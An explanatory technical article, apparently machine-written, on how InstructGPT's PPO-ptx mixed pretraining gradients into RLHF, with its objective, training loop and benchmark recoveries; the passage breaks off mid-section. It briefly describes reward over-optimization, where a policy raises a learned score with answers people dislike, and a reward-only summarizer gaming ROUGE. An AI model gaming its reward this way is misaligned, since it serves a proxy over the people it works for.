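# PPO-ptx: How InstructGPT Mixed Pretraining Gradients into Reinforcement Learning, and What It Gained and Lost

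## InstructGPT's training and the benchmark scores it lowered

PPO-ptx is a method for fine-tuning a language model on human feedback while continuing to train it on ordinary text. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) introduced it with InstructGPT, a family of models that OpenAI made by training its earlier model GPT-3 to follow written instructions. The paper reports that this training improved responses to the prompts OpenAI's customers typed, but lowered GPT-3's scores on several public tests of reading comprehension, common-sense inference and translation. With PPO-ptx, OpenAI tried to recover those scores while keeping the improvement.

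### From predicting text to following instructions

OpenAI pretrained GPT-3 on a large body of internet text. In pretraining, a model receives a stretch of text and assigns a probability to every token (a word or piece of a word) that might come next. The training algorithm then adjusts the model's parameters, the numbers that determine its predictions, to raise the probability of the token that actually came next. It repeats this over hundreds of billions of tokens. The model can learn tasks such as translation without anyone specifying them, because translating helps it predict pages where a French sentence appears beside its English version.

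A model trained this way continues text, which is often different from doing what the text asks. Ouyang and colleagues illustrate this with a hand-picked prompt, a request in French for a short story about a frog that travels in time to ancient Greece. The largest GPT-3 returned three more story assignments, a plausible continuation if the request came from a page of classroom exercises.

To close this gap, OpenAI took GPT-3 models with 1.3 billion, 6 billion and 175 billion parameters (1.3B, 6B and 175B) and trained them further in three stages.

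Training began with supervised fine-tuning (SFT). OpenAI hired about 40 contractors, whom it calls labelers, to write good answers to prompts, and trained GPT-3 to imitate them. SFT still trains the model to predict the next token, but on a much smaller and more carefully chosen set of texts than pretraining does. The set had about 13,000 training prompts with their answers. Labelers wrote most of these prompts themselves, and customers supplied about 1,400. OpenAI made two versions of the SFT models. The version it used as a baseline went through the answers 16 times. The version it used to start reinforcement learning went through them twice, with 10% pretraining text mixed in.

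Imitation has a weakness that Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, had already pointed out: the training objective does not distinguish an invented fact from a harmless choice between synonyms. Human judgments of whole answers can make that distinction. For about 33,000 prompts, OpenAI therefore had labelers rank between four and nine model answers from best to worst, and it used the rankings to train a reward model, which takes a prompt and an answer and gives back a single score. A ranking of nine answers yields 36 pairs. For each pair, training minimizes

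$$-\log \sigma\big(r(x, y_w) - r(x, y_l)\big)$$

where *x* is the prompt, *y_w* the answer that the labeler preferred, *y_l* the other answer, *r* the score, and σ the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1. The loss shrinks as the preferred answer's score rises above the other's. A gap between two scores thus has a definite meaning. Equal scores predict that a labeler is as likely to choose one answer as the other, while a gap of 1 predicts that the labeler will choose the higher-scoring answer about 73% of the time.

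The reward model is a usable but rough substitute for human judgment. Ouyang and colleagues found that reward models predicted the choices of labelers whose rankings were in their training data 72.4% of the time, and those of other labelers 69.6% of the time. Labelers agreed with one another at about the same rate, 72.6%. OpenAI used one 6B reward model for policies of all three sizes because training was less stable at 175B and reinforcement learning with the larger model would have required far more compute.

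### What PPO does with a score

In the last stage, OpenAI trained the SFT model, now called the policy, by reinforcement learning against the reward model. This stage used about 31,000 prompts, all from customers, and needed no human-written answers. An episode consisted of one prompt, one answer generated by the policy, and a score from the reward model. OpenAI ran 256,000 episodes, so each prompt came up about eight times.

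An answer may run to hundreds of tokens but earns a single score. Proximal policy optimization (PPO) turns this score into changes in the probabilities of individual tokens. Alongside the policy, it trains a second network, the value function, which predicts the score at each point in the answer. When an answer turns out better than expected, PPO makes its tokens more probable, and when it turns out worse, less probable. "Proximal" refers to a limit on the size of each step. PPO compares each token's new probability with its probability when the policy generated the answer. Once the ratio has risen by more than 20% for a token PPO is making more probable, or fallen by more than 20% for one it is making less probable, moving it further doesn't improve the objective. The limit makes sense because a batch of answers is informative about policies close to the one that produced it, and much less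 so about distant ones. After these updates, the policy generates new answers and the process repeats.

PPO trains the policy to raise the reward model's score, which is only an estimate of what labelers like. With enough training, the policy can arrive at answers that score well but that people would dislike, a problem researchers call over-optimization. OpenAI guards against it by subtracting a KL penalty from the reward. Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far one probability distribution is from another. For each token in an answer, the training code divides the probability the policy assigned to it by the probability the SFT model would have assigned, takes the logarithm of that ratio, and multiplies it by a weight, β, which OpenAI set at 0.02. If the policy has made a token ten times as likely as it was under the SFT model, the penalty is 0.02 × 2.3, or about 0.05. A hundred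 such tokens would lower the answer's reward by 4.6 points, on a scale where a gap of one point already marks a clear preference.

Stiennon and colleagues, whose method OpenAI followed here, give two reasons for the penalty. It discourages the policy from giving only one kind of answer, and it keeps the answers similar to those the reward model was trained on, for which its scores are most reliable.

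OpenAI trained the plain PPO model with only the reward and the KL penalty. The PPO-ptx model, normally called "InstructGPT" in the paper, adds a term for pretraining text. Labelers preferred the 175B PPO-ptx model's answers to those of the 175B GPT-3 about 85% of the time.

All of this training took far less computing power than pretraining. GPT-3 had required 3,640 petaflop/s-days (one is a day of computing at a million billion operations a second), while the 175B SFT model took 4.9 and the 175B PPO-ptx model 60. In *Aligning language models to follow instructions* (2022), which announced the models, OpenAI suggests thinking of fine-tuning as unlocking abilities that GPT-3 already had, since so short a training run can teach only a limited amount that is new. If that is right, damage to those abilities is serious, because fine-tuning on customer prompts is a poor way to relearn them.

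### Four benchmarks

OpenAI tested its models on fourteen public datasets, and Ouyang and colleagues single out four on which reinforcement learning lowered the scores. When the prompts contained solved examples, the 175B plain PPO model lost about 3 to 18 points on these four.

SQuADv2 tests whether a model can find an answer in a passage and recognize when the passage does not contain one. Rajpurkar, Jia and Liang (2018), in *Know What You Don't Know*, built it by adding over 50,000 unanswerable questions to an older dataset. One of their passages, on the Endangered Species Act, mentions an unnamed 1937 treaty on whaling and, just after it, the Bald Eagle Protection Act of 1940. The question is what the 1937 treaty was called. A careless reader will answer with the Bald Eagle Protection Act, but the right response is to abstain, and OpenAI prompted the model to answer "Not in background"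 in such cases. Half of the 11,873 questions in the set OpenAI used are unanswerable. Under the dataset's scoring rule, a system that always abstained would get about 50 points out of 100, while people score 89.

DROP's questions are also about a passage, but answering them takes some counting, comparing or arithmetic. Ouyang and colleagues give an example with census figures for a city: 12.0% of residents are under 18, 55.2% are 18 to 24, 15.3% are 25 to 44, and two older groups are smaller. The question is which age group had the second most people, and the answer is "25 to 44".

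Both datasets use F1, which measures the overlap in words between the model's answer and the expected one. F1 is the harmonic mean of the share of the model's words that appear in the expected answer and the share of the expected answer's words that appear in the model's. If the expected answer is "25 to 44", a model that gives exactly those words earns the full score. "People aged 25 to 44 came second" is just as correct, but only three of its seven words match, so its F1 is 0.6 (or 60, on the usual scale of 100). A fall in F1 can therefore come from wordier answers as well as from worse reading, which matters for models trained to please people who read their answers.

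HellaSwag avoids that problem because the model writes nothing. It receives the start of a description and four possible endings. In one item, a man and a woman do acrobatic jumps on water skis, a boat goes by empty, and some men jump and turn. The endings include a person surfing the boat's waves and a group of people undressing to do "half jumps" in the river. OpenAI counted the ending with the highest average log probability per token as the model's choice. The metric is accuracy, and random guessing yields 25%.

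The translation test uses French-to-English examples from the 2015 Workshop on Statistical Machine Translation (WMT). A typical item is "Je suis payé de manière décente, mais pas de manière extravagante", which means roughly "I am paid decently, but not extravagantly". The metric, BLEU, counts how many short sequences of words the model's translation shares with a human reference translation, and it penalizes translations that are too short. Scores also run from 0 to 100. A good translation loses points if it uses different words from the reference.

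OpenAI ran each test both zero-shot and few-shot. A zero-shot prompt contains an instruction and the test item. A few-shot prompt also contains solved examples, which show the model what kind of answer to give and in what format. The examples do not change the model's parameters.

| Benchmark | Test items | Solved examples in the few-shot prompt | Metric |
|---|---|---|---|
| SQuADv2 | 11,873 | 4 passages with questions | F1 |
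| DROP | 9,536 | 4 passages with questions | F1 |
| HellaSwag | 10,042 | 15 paragraphs | Accuracy |
| WMT 2015 French to English | 1,500 | 15 sentence pairs | BLEU |

### The alignment tax

OpenAI called these losses an "alignment tax," meaning capability that a model loses as a side effect of training it to behave as people want. The phrase is a little older than InstructGPT. Wiktionary's earliest example is a 2019 talk by Paul Christiano, later a co-author of the InstructGPT paper, who credited the idea to the AI writer Eliezer Yudkowsky. Some writers use the term more broadly. The definition on LessWrong, a forum where people often discuss AI alignment, also includes extra developer time and computing power.

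A few months before InstructGPT, *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment* (Askell, Bai and colleagues at Anthropic, 2021) tried to measure such a tax. The researchers placed fourteen sample conversations with a polite, helpful and accurate assistant before a model's input, and compared its test scores with and without them. On Python programming problems, the conversations hurt the smaller models, but models with 13 and 52 billion parameters did somewhat better with them. On Lambada, a test of word prediction, scores fell slightly at every size. These results were reassuring about prompting, but Askell and colleagues cautioned that more intensive methods might still reduce performance. Reinforcement learning is more intensive than prompting because it changes the model's parameters.

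OpenAI was concerned about the lower scores because, it argued, developers are less likely to use an alignment method that makes a model worse at things people want. Ouyang and colleagues extend this concern to future, highly capable systems, where a large performance loss would give people a reason to run the unaligned version.

A lower score on DROP may matter little to customers who mostly want stories, drafts and ideas. Labelers sorted the customer prompts into categories, and open-ended generation (45.6%) and brainstorming (11.2%) together made up about 57%, while classification and question answering made up about 18%. Ouyang and colleagues argue that public benchmarks poorly reflect how people use their models. But 18% of a commercial service is still a lot of requests, and some of those customers would notice if a general-purpose model got worse at reading passages.

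The same figures suggest why the losses occurred. They describe the reward model's prompts, and the mix for reinforcement learning was similar. Most question-answering prompts were open questions with no passage to read, such as who built the Statue of Liberty. Questions about a supplied text, which SQuADv2 and DROP test, made up 2.6% of the prompts. Translation was a small part of the "rewrite" category, which made up 6.6%, and about 96% of the whole dataset was in English. So the reward model had few chances to penalize a policy for getting worse at reading or translation, and the KL penalty measured drift only on answers to these same customer prompts.

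OpenAI wanted to keep the improvement that labelers saw while protecting abilities that its customers' prompts rarely required. GPT-3 had acquired those abilities from its pretraining text, and PPO-ptx trains the model on that text again during reinforcement learning.

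## The combined objective and what happens in one training step

Ouyang and colleagues write everything that PPO-ptx training tries to maximize as one formula, Equation 2 of their paper:

$$\text{objective}(\phi) = \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D_{\pi_\phi^{\mathrm{RL}}}}\left[ r_\theta(x,y) - \beta \log\frac{\pi_\phi^{\mathrm{RL}}(y\mid x)}{\pi^{\mathrm{SFT}}(y\mid x)} \right] + \gamma\, \mathbb{E}_{x\sim D_{\mathrm{pretrain}}}\left[\log \pi_\phi^{\mathrm{RL}}(x)\right]$$

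Training adjusts φ, the parameters of the policy π^RL, to increase the value of the whole expression. The reward model *r* and the SFT model π^SFT stay fixed. Each E is an average over the texts specified in its subscript.

The first E averages over the episodes. Here *x* is a customer's prompt and *y* is an answer the policy generated, so the texts in this average change as the policy changes. The bracket contains the reward model's score for the answer minus the KL penalty, which is weighted by β = 0.02. OpenAI shifted all the scores by a constant so that the answers its labelers had written averaged zero. A positive score therefore means that an answer scored higher than the labelers' answers did on average. The shift does not affect the reward model's predictions, because the model learns only from differences between scores.

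After the second E, *x* has another meaning. It is now a stretch of text that OpenAI drew at random from GPT-3's training data, with no division into prompt and answer. A language model gives such a text a probability by predicting its tokens one after another, so the logarithm is a sum over tokens:

$$\log \pi(x) = \sum_t \log \pi(x_t \mid x_1, \dots, x_{t-1})$$

If a policy gives the three tokens of a very short text probabilities of 0.5, 0.2 and 0.9, the log-likelihood is −0.69 − 1.61 − 0.11, or about −2.4. Raising the middle probability to 0.3 would raise the total to −2.0. GPT-3's original training raised this same quantity. The pretraining coefficient γ sets the weight of the log-likelihood in the PPO-ptx objective, and setting γ to 0 gives the objective for the plain PPO model.

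### Two ways to change a token's probability

The pretraining term is ordinary language-model training that runs alongside reinforcement learning. No reward model scores the pretraining text, the policy does not generate it, and PPO's clipping does not apply to it. Lambert, in the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, describes the term as an additional reward for doing well at next-token prediction, which is a fair description of its place in the formula because a higher likelihood raises the objective.

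The gradients make the relation between the two clearer. A gradient lists, for every parameter, how a small change in it would affect some quantity. As Lambert explains, PPO and its relatives share one basic form, in which each token of a sampled answer contributes

$$A_t \, \nabla_\phi \log \pi_\phi(y_t \mid x, y_1, \dots, y_{t-1})$$

The part after *A* is the direction in which to move the parameters to make that token more likely. The advantage, *A*, is the outcome minus the value function's prediction, so when the outcome is worse than predicted, *A* is negative and reverses the direction. A token of pretraining text contributes the same kind of gradient, with a constant 1 in place of the advantage. So PPO can push the probability of tokens the policy wrote up or down, while the pretraining term always pushes up the probability of tokens from GPT-3's training data.

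The pretraining term produces larger gradients for tokens that the policy predicts poorly. A model computes each token's probability from raw numbers called logits, and the gradient of the correct token's log probability with respect to its own logit is one minus its probability. This gradient is 0.05 for a token with a probability of 95% and 0.95 for one with a probability of 5%. If reinforcement learning has made the policy worse at predicting an English sentence that follows its French original, the tokens of that sentence will produce larger gradients than they did before.

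Clipping enters only on the PPO side. For each token, PPO replaces the reward part of the objective with

$$\min\big(\rho_t A_t,\ \text{clip}(\rho_t,\, 0.8,\, 1.2)\, A_t\big)$$

where ρ is the ratio of the token's new probability to its old one. Past PPO's 20% limit, the token's PPO gradient is zero. The pretraining gradient has no such cutoff. It also acts on the same parameters, so it can itself move the probabilities of tokens in the sampled answers, and clipping will not stop it.

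### Earlier objectives that added likelihood

Researchers had combined likelihood with other training goals well before 2022. In *Improving Language Understanding by Generative Pre-Training*, Radford, Narasimhan and colleagues (2018) fine-tuned the first GPT model on labeled tasks such as classification and question answering. They added 0.5 times the log-likelihood of the text in the labeled dataset to the log-probability of the correct label, and found that this sped up learning and helped the model generalize. They did not use the pretraining corpus of over 7,000 unpublished books during fine-tuning, so the added term helped the model learn the new task but gave it little practice on what it had learned from the books.

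The practice of mixing likelihood with reward came from translation and summarization. In *Google's Neural Machine Translation System*, Wu and colleagues (2016) first trained a translation model on likelihood alone. They then refined it to maximize a reward between 0 and 1 for sharing word sequences with a human translation, plus 0.017 times the log-likelihood of that translation. They kept the likelihood term to stabilize training. OpenAI's pretraining term seems to have had a similar side benefit. When OpenAI tried a range of learning rates (which set the size of each update) on its 1.3B and 6B models, every plain PPO run with a rate above 8.05 × 10⁻⁶ diverged, while runs with pretraining text were less sensitive to the learning rate.

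In *A Deep Reinforced Model for Abstractive Summarization*, Paulus and colleagues (2017) had a motive closer to OpenAI's. They rewarded a news summarizer for ROUGE, a measure of overlap with a reference summary. They worried that a model could raise its ROUGE score without writing anything a person would want to read, so they mixed the likelihood of the reference summaries into the training objective. Five people then rated each model's summaries of 100 articles on a scale from 1 to 10.

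| Training objective | ROUGE-1 | Readability | Relevance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Likelihood only | 38.30 | 6.76 | 7.14 |
| Reward only | 41.16 | 4.18 | 6.32 |
| Reward and likelihood | 39.87 | 7.04 | 7.45 |

The model trained only on reward wrote the worst summaries, even though it had the highest ROUGE score. Its summary of a Formula 1 race trailed off into fragments such as "Lewis Hamilton has. In 11 races." Adding likelihood to the objective lowered the ROUGE score by about one point and fixed most of these problems.

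In both the translation and the summarization work, the likelihood term used human-written outputs for the same inputs that the reward covered, which kept the model good at the task it was training on. OpenAI's pretraining text, by contrast, was unrelated to the customers' prompts.

### One training step

PPO-ptx optimizes the combined objective in a loop, which Ouyang and colleagues describe in an appendix. Each round starts with a batch of 512 episodes. In each episode, the policy answers one customer prompt, sampling each token from the probabilities it assigns. The reward model scores the finished answers, and the training code subtracts the KL penalty token by token.

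The code then turns these rewards into an advantage for each token. Suppose a three-token answer receives a score of 1.5, with KL deductions of 0.01, 0.05 and 0. The rewards from each token to the end of the answer add up to 1.44, 1.45 and 1.50. If the value function predicted 1.0, 1.2 and 1.6 at those points, the advantages are +0.44, +0.25 and −0.10, and PPO will make the first two tokens more likely and the last one less likely. This is the simplest version of the calculation; OpenAI used a refinement, generalized advantage estimation, that combines prediction errors from several tokens. OpenAI applied no discount for delay, so the score at the end of an answer counts in full for its opening words.

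Next, the code splits the batch at random into 8 minibatches of 64 episodes. For each minibatch it does the following:

1. It computes the PPO gradient from the 64 episodes and stores it in a buffer, which has one entry for every parameter of the policy.
2. It takes 512 pretraining examples, eight for each episode, and computes the gradient of their log-likelihood.
3. It multiplies that gradient by 27.8 and adds it to the same buffer.
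4. It updates the policy once, using the total.

Computing the gradients in turn gives the same total as computing them together, because the gradient of a sum is the sum of the gradients. It also saves memory, since the hardware never has to hold the intermediate results of both calculations at once. In pseudocode:

```
repeat about 500 times:
    prompts    = sample(customer_prompts, 512)
    answers    = policy.generate(prompts)
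    rewards    = reward_model(prompts, answers)
                 - 0.02 * log_ratio(policy, sft_model, answers)
    advantages = estimate_advantages(rewards, value_function)

    for minibatch in random_split(episodes, parts = 8):
        buffer  = gradient(ppo_objective(policy, minibatch))
        text    = sample(pretraining_data, 512)
        buffer += 27.8 * gradient(log_likelihood(policy, text))
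        policy.update(buffer)
        value_function.update(minibatch)
```

The value function, which has 6 billion parameters, is trained only on episodes, so the pretraining text trains only the policy. Each episode contributes to a single update. On the first of the eight minibatches, the policy is still identical to the one that generated the answers, so every ratio ρ equals 1 and clipping can affect only the seven later updates. After the eighth minibatch, the code discards the batch, and the slightly changed policy generates answers to new prompts.

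Over a full run, the quantities add up as follows.

| | Per update | Per batch | Full run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Episodes | 64 | 512 | 256,000 |
| Pretraining examples | 512 | 4,096 | about 2 million |
| Updates to the policy | 1 | 8 | about 4,000 |

If each of the two million pretraining examples filled the models' context window of about 2,000 tokens, the policy went through some 4 billion tokens of pretraining text during reinforcement learning. The published compute figures are consistent with this estimate. Training takes about six operations per parameter for each token, by the usual rule of thumb, which comes to roughly 50 petaflop/s-days for 4 billion tokens and 175 billion parameters. Training the 175B PPO-ptx model took 60 petaflop/s-days in all. If the estimate is about right, most of the computation in InstructGPT's reinforcement learning stage went into next-token prediction.

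### What the 27.8 multiplies

The coefficient of 27.8 multiplies the pretraining gradient, so its effect also depends on the size of that gradient. It does not mean that the pretraining text matters 27.8 times as much as the reward.

With the same γ, the pretraining term can reverse the PPO update for one parameter and only weaken it for another. In an invented example, two parameters each have a pretraining gradient of −0.01, which becomes −0.28 when multiplied by γ. The first has a PPO gradient of +0.50, so the sum is +0.22 and the parameter moves in the same direction as under PPO alone, but less far. The second has a PPO gradient of only +0.05, so the sum is −0.23 and the parameter moves in the opposite direction.

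The sizes of the raw gradients depend partly on whether the code sums or averages a text's log-likelihood over its tokens. Equation 2 uses the sum, while training code often uses the average. For a text of 2,000 tokens, the sum is 2,000 times the average, so a coefficient of 27.8 on the average has the same effect as one of about 0.014 on the sum. Copying 27.8 from code that averages into code that sums would make the pretraining term 2,000 times too strong for such a text.

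The PPO gradient has the same ambiguity. Lambert gives an example with two answers, of 4 and 7 tokens, in which every token has the same advantage. If the code averages within each answer and then across answers, each token gets a gradient of 0.25 in the short answer and 0.14 in the long one. If it averages over all eleven tokens at once, each gets 0.18. Both conventions are valid, but they call for different values of γ.

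The relative weight of the pretraining text also depends on whether the program rescales advantages. Many PPO programs rescale them to have the same spread in every batch, so the scale of the rewards doesn't affect the PPO gradient. Without this step, doubling every reward would double the PPO gradient and halve the relative weight of the pretraining text, even if γ stayed the same.

The pretraining gradient should also change in size during training. GPT-3 had already learned from this text, so the gradients from its remaining errors on individual tokens point in many directions and largely cancel when the code averages them over hundreds of documents. This average may be modest even after it is multiplied by γ, which is 27.8. As reinforcement learning moves the policy away from what GPT-3 learned, the gradients begin to align and their average grows. On this reading, the term pulls the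 policy back harder the further it has moved, even though γ stays constant.

The ratio between the two gradients matters more than their absolute size because OpenAI's optimizer, Adam, divides each parameter's change by a running measure of how large its recent gradients have been. Doubling both gradients would therefore leave the updates almost the same. Raising γ alone makes the pretraining text account for more of each step and the reward for less, while the step's overall size changes little.

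The summarization work shows that the size of a mixing weight can be a misleading measure of a loss term's importance. *A Deep Reinforced Model for Abstractive Summarization* describes its weight as a scaling factor for the difference in magnitude between the two losses. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Text Summarization* (2022), which reuses the setting, gives the weights as 0.0016 for likelihood and 0.9984 for reward. Even with that small weight, the likelihood term raised readability from 4.18 to 7.04. OpenAI's 27.8 is a scaling factor of the same kind, found by trying a range of values.

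### The model that both versions started from

OpenAI started both the plain PPO and PPO-ptx models from an SFT model trained with 10% pretraining data in its mix, so even the plain PPO model had seen some pretraining text during fine-tuning. OpenAI chose the SFT model's learning rate to get low losses on both the demonstrations and the pretraining text, partly to preserve GPT-3's existing abilities.

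Comparing the two versions therefore shows what the pretraining term adds during reinforcement learning, but not what would happen to a model trained on no pretraining text at any stage of fine-tuning, which might have lost more. The starting model was trained on little pretraining text, though. If the 10% refers to examples, its two passes through the labelers' answers included fewer than 3,000 pieces of pretraining text, while the PPO-ptx model's later training used about 2 million.

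OpenAI tested this choice in a small experiment. It trained starting models for one or two passes with 0%, 10% or 50% pretraining data, ran PPO from them, and had people rate the resulting answers. Only the 10% setting stood out. Ouyang and colleagues call the mix helpful for PPO training, but they write that the results did not seem sensitive to the exact choice, so this is weak evidence that 10% was better than 0%. The ratings were also Likert scores of how good an answer looked to a labeler, so they don't show whether the early mix helped with reading comprehension or translation.

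Two details complicate comparisons between the published models. Reinforcement learning did not start from OpenAI's 16-pass SFT baseline, so the difference in benchmark scores between that baseline and the plain PPO model does not measure the effect of reinforcement learning. OpenAI also searched for learning rates with and without the pretraining term and kept the checkpoints with the highest Likert scores, so the final plain PPO and PPO-ptx models may differ in learning rate as well as in γ. A different learning rate probably matters less than two million pretraining examples, but a difference of about a point on a benchmark need not come from the pretraining term.

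## How much was recovered on SQuAD, DROP, HellaSwag and translation

When prompts contained solved examples, the 175B PPO-ptx model regained all the points that plain PPO had lost on SQuADv2 and about three quarters of those lost on DROP and translation. On HellaSwag, it scored higher than GPT-3. Without solved examples, it regained less, including only about 15% of the points lost on DROP.

These figures come from an appendix table in which Ouyang and colleagues list the scores of every model at every size. They do not calculate how much of each loss the pretraining term recovered, but it follows from their scores:

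$$\text{recovered share} = \frac{\text{PPO-ptx} - \text{plain PPO}}{\text{GPT-3} - \text{plain PPO}}$$

A share of 0% means that the pretraining term made no difference, 100% means that the PPO-ptx model matched GPT-3, and anything higher means that it did better than GPT-3. For the 175B models, with HellaSwag accuracy in percent:

| Benchmark | Prompt | GPT-3 | Plain PPO | PPO-ptx | Recovered share |
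|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SQuADv2 (F1) | Few-shot | 69.75 | 51.95 | 69.93 | 101% |
| DROP (F1) | Few-shot | 35.27 | 27.78 | 33.34 | 74% |
| HellaSwag (accuracy) | Few-shot | 79.1 | 75.9 | 82.0 | 191% |
| French to English (BLEU) | Few-shot | 39.93 | 26.58 | 36.76 | 76% |
| SQuADv2 (F1) | Zero-shot | 64.30 | 43.68 | 59.85 | 78% |
| DROP (F1) | Zero-shot | 27.53 | 13.08 | 15.23 | 15% |
| HellaSwag (accuracy) | Zero-shot | 78.1 | 74.3 | 80.7 | 168% |
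| French to English (BLEU) | Zero-shot | 38.92 | 24.16 | 34.28 | 69% |

The percentages need reading alongside the points. HellaSwag has the highest share, but plain PPO had cost it only 3 to 4 points, so a gain of 6 was enough. The few-shot gain on SQuADv2 was three times as large, at 18 points, and yields a share of only 101%. (OpenAI also used SQuADv2 and DROP when it chose the pretraining coefficient, which may flatter those two results a little.)

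Some of the differences are too small to mean anything. SQuADv2, DROP and HellaSwag each have roughly 10,000 questions, so the chance selection of questions could move a score by up to about a point either way. The PPO-ptx model's 0.18-point lead over GPT-3 on few-shot SQuADv2 is therefore a tie, while its 2.9-point lead on few-shot HellaSwag is well outside that range. Ouyang and colleagues have no error bars for translation because their scoring software did not output them.

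On SQuADv2 and translation, the 175B plain PPO model scored below the 6B plain PPO model, both zero-shot and few-shot. Its few-shot translation score of 26.58 was even below the 31.37 of the 1.3B GPT-3. On these tasks, reinforcement learning had eliminated the benefit of having at least 29 times as many parameters. With the pretraining term added, the largest model again did best. The remaining few-shot losses on DROP and translation were smaller than the difference between the 175B and 6B versions of GPT-3. On zero-shot DROP, however, the 175B PPO-ptx model scored 15.23, below the 17.68 of the 1.3B GPT-3.

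### The claim about all datasets

In the main text of their paper, Ouyang and colleagues write that adding pretraining updates mitigates the regressions "on all datasets", citing a graph of few-shot results. The claim holds for few-shot prompts, where the PPO-ptx model beat the plain PPO model on all four benchmarks at all three model sizes.

The zero-shot results are more mixed. The PPO-ptx model was clearly ahead in eight of the twelve comparisons. The two models were within 0.2 points of each other in three, and the PPO-ptx model was behind in one, DROP at 6B. All four exceptions were on SQuADv2 and DROP at the two smaller sizes.

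The same passage also understates the PPO-ptx model's performance on SQuADv2, which it lists among the benchmarks where the model still lags behind GPT-3. The model does lag on zero-shot scores at every size, but on few-shot scores it matches GPT-3 at 175B and is 1.5 points ahead at 6B.

OpenAI went further in its announcement, writing that "we don't have to compromise on GPT-3's capabilities", as measured by academic tests, and that the mix surpassed GPT-3 in several cases. The 175B PPO-ptx model did beat GPT-3 on HellaSwag and a couple of the smaller tasks discussed below. But the zero-shot DROP score fell from 27.5 to 15.2 and the translation score fell by 3 to 5 points, which is hard to reconcile with the claim of no compromise.

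How much weight each kind of prompt deserves depends on how people use the model. GPT-3's users often had to supply solved examples to get the behavior they wanted, so few-shot scores are a fair test of whether InstructGPT could replace GPT-3 in software that already did this. But InstructGPT appealed to customers because they could just type an instruction. The zero-shot prompts are closer to that use. The DROP prompt, for example, asks the model to answer each question using information in the preceding passage, then gives the passage and the question. On these four benchmarks, the 175B plain PPO model's losses were larger in the zero-shot setting too, by between 0.6 and 7 points.

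### Recovery in the smaller models

OpenAI used the same pretraining coefficient at all three model sizes. Each group of three scores in the next table is for GPT-3, plain PPO and PPO-ptx, in that order.

| Benchmark and size | Zero-shot scores | Recovered share | Few-shot scores | Recovered share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SQuADv2, 1.3B | 51.97 / 45.37 / 45.46 | 1% | 58.86 / 48.11 / 58.33 | 95% |
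| SQuADv2, 6B | 58.66 / 47.42 / 47.23 | −2% | 62.33 / 52.34 / 63.78 | 115% |
| DROP, 1.3B | 17.68 / 14.70 / 14.71 | 0% | 25.43 / 21.61 / 23.89 | 60% |
| DROP, 6B | 19.96 / 12.34 / 10.64 | −22% | 30.08 / 27.11 / 29.39 | 77% |
| HellaSwag, 1.3B | 54.9 / 50.7 / 55.2 | 107% | 55.0 / 53.0 / 55.9 | 145% |
| HellaSwag, 6B | 67.3 / 64.6 / 69.0 | 163% | 67.7 / 67.1 / 69.4 | 383% |
| French to English, 1.3B | 30.65 / 19.85 / 25.77 | 55% | 31.37 / 21.65 / 27.67 | 62% |
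| French to English, 6B | 34.99 / 25.22 / 30.41 | 53% | 35.49 / 29.96 / 33.56 | 65% |

The few-shot pattern resembles the one at 175B. SQuADv2 recovers almost completely, while DROP and translation recover by 60% to 77%. HellaSwag's 383% recovery at 6B is so high because plain PPO had lost only 0.6 points there, and PPO-ptx gained 2.3 points over plain PPO.

On zero-shot SQuADv2 and DROP, the smaller models recovered essentially none of the loss. But the same models recovered 60% or more of the loss on the same questions when the prompt included four solved passages. At 1.3B, the pretraining term raised the SQuADv2 score by 0.09 points without examples and by 10.22 points with them.

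At 6B, the zero-shot DROP score falls from 12.34 with PPO to 10.64 with PPO-ptx, a larger drop than chance variation in the test questions would explain. It is safe to say that PPO-ptx showed no recovery here, but not that pretraining text harms zero-shot reading, because OpenAI published only one model of each kind and the two may have used different learning rates.

Translation, by contrast, recovers more than half of the loss at every model size, with or without examples in the prompt, but never returns to GPT-3's level. The pretraining text, like the customers' prompts, was mostly English, which might explain the remaining gap, though OpenAI did not test this.

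### How OpenAI scored the answers

On SQuADv2, DROP and translation, the model writes its own answers. OpenAI generated them at temperature 0, so the model always output its most probable next token and random sampling did not affect the scores. A scoring program then compared each answer, up to its first line break, with the reference.

The cut is reasonable for a model like GPT-3, which tends to finish its answer and then generate another question, but it can unfairly penalize a model that formats its answers differently. If a model wrote "Here is the translation:" and put the English sentence on the next line, the program would score those four words and discard the translation. Ouyang and colleagues do not report how often anything like this happened.

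Standard SQuAD-style F1 scoring, as described in *BOS Summary* (2026), which uses it, converts both texts to lowercase and removes punctuation, extra spaces and the articles "a", "an" and "the" before counting shared words. "The Supreme Court." and "supreme court" therefore count as identical, but a full sentence containing the right answer still loses points for its extra words.

A sample output in the InstructGPT paper shows how F1 scoring can penalize a correct answer for being a full sentence. A labeler's prompt gave a news report on the death of Justice Ruth Bader Ginsburg and asked three questions about it, the first being who announced the death. GPT-3 answered "Chief Justice John Roberts", but the report attributes the announcement to the Supreme Court. The PPO-ptx model answered "The Supreme Court announced Ginsburg's death." Against a reference of "the Supreme Court", this correct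 answer would get an F1 of 57 out of 100, because only two of its five counted words match. GPT-3's wrong answer would get 0, so F1 would still rank the correct answer higher.

The second question asked for Ginsburg's statement to her granddaughter. GPT-3 copied the quotation word for word and would get an F1 of 100. The PPO-ptx model paraphrased it as a plea that the president not replace her before his term ended. The paraphrase is a bit loose, but a reader would see what it refers to. It shares only "president" and "not" with the quotation, so its F1 would be 13.

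OpenAI picked this single prompt from a set of 15 to show a range of tasks, and it is not from a benchmark. But a larger experiment found the same problem. *Evaluating Correctness and Faithfulness of Instruction-Following Models for Question Answering* (2023) tested four instruction-following models, including a later relative of InstructGPT, on answering questions using passages from Wikipedia, with no solved examples in the prompts. Graduate students judged 1,200 of the answers and found 961 correct.

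| Students' judgment | Average F1 | Average recall |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 45 | 85 |
| Incorrect | 10 | 23 |

Recall is the share of the reference answer's words that appear in the model's answer, so extra words do not lower it. The correct answers contained most of the reference's words but lost more than half of the available F1. More than a third of the 1,200 answers were correct but had an F1 of 30 or less, most often because they were more elaborate than the reference. For example, "One Direction are from London, England" gets an F1 of 50 when the reference is "London, England".

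### Lost ability or a change of style

The solved examples in a few-shot prompt show the model how short an answer should be, so comparing zero-shot with few-shot scores helps to tell whether a lower score comes from worse reading comprehension or from wordier answers.

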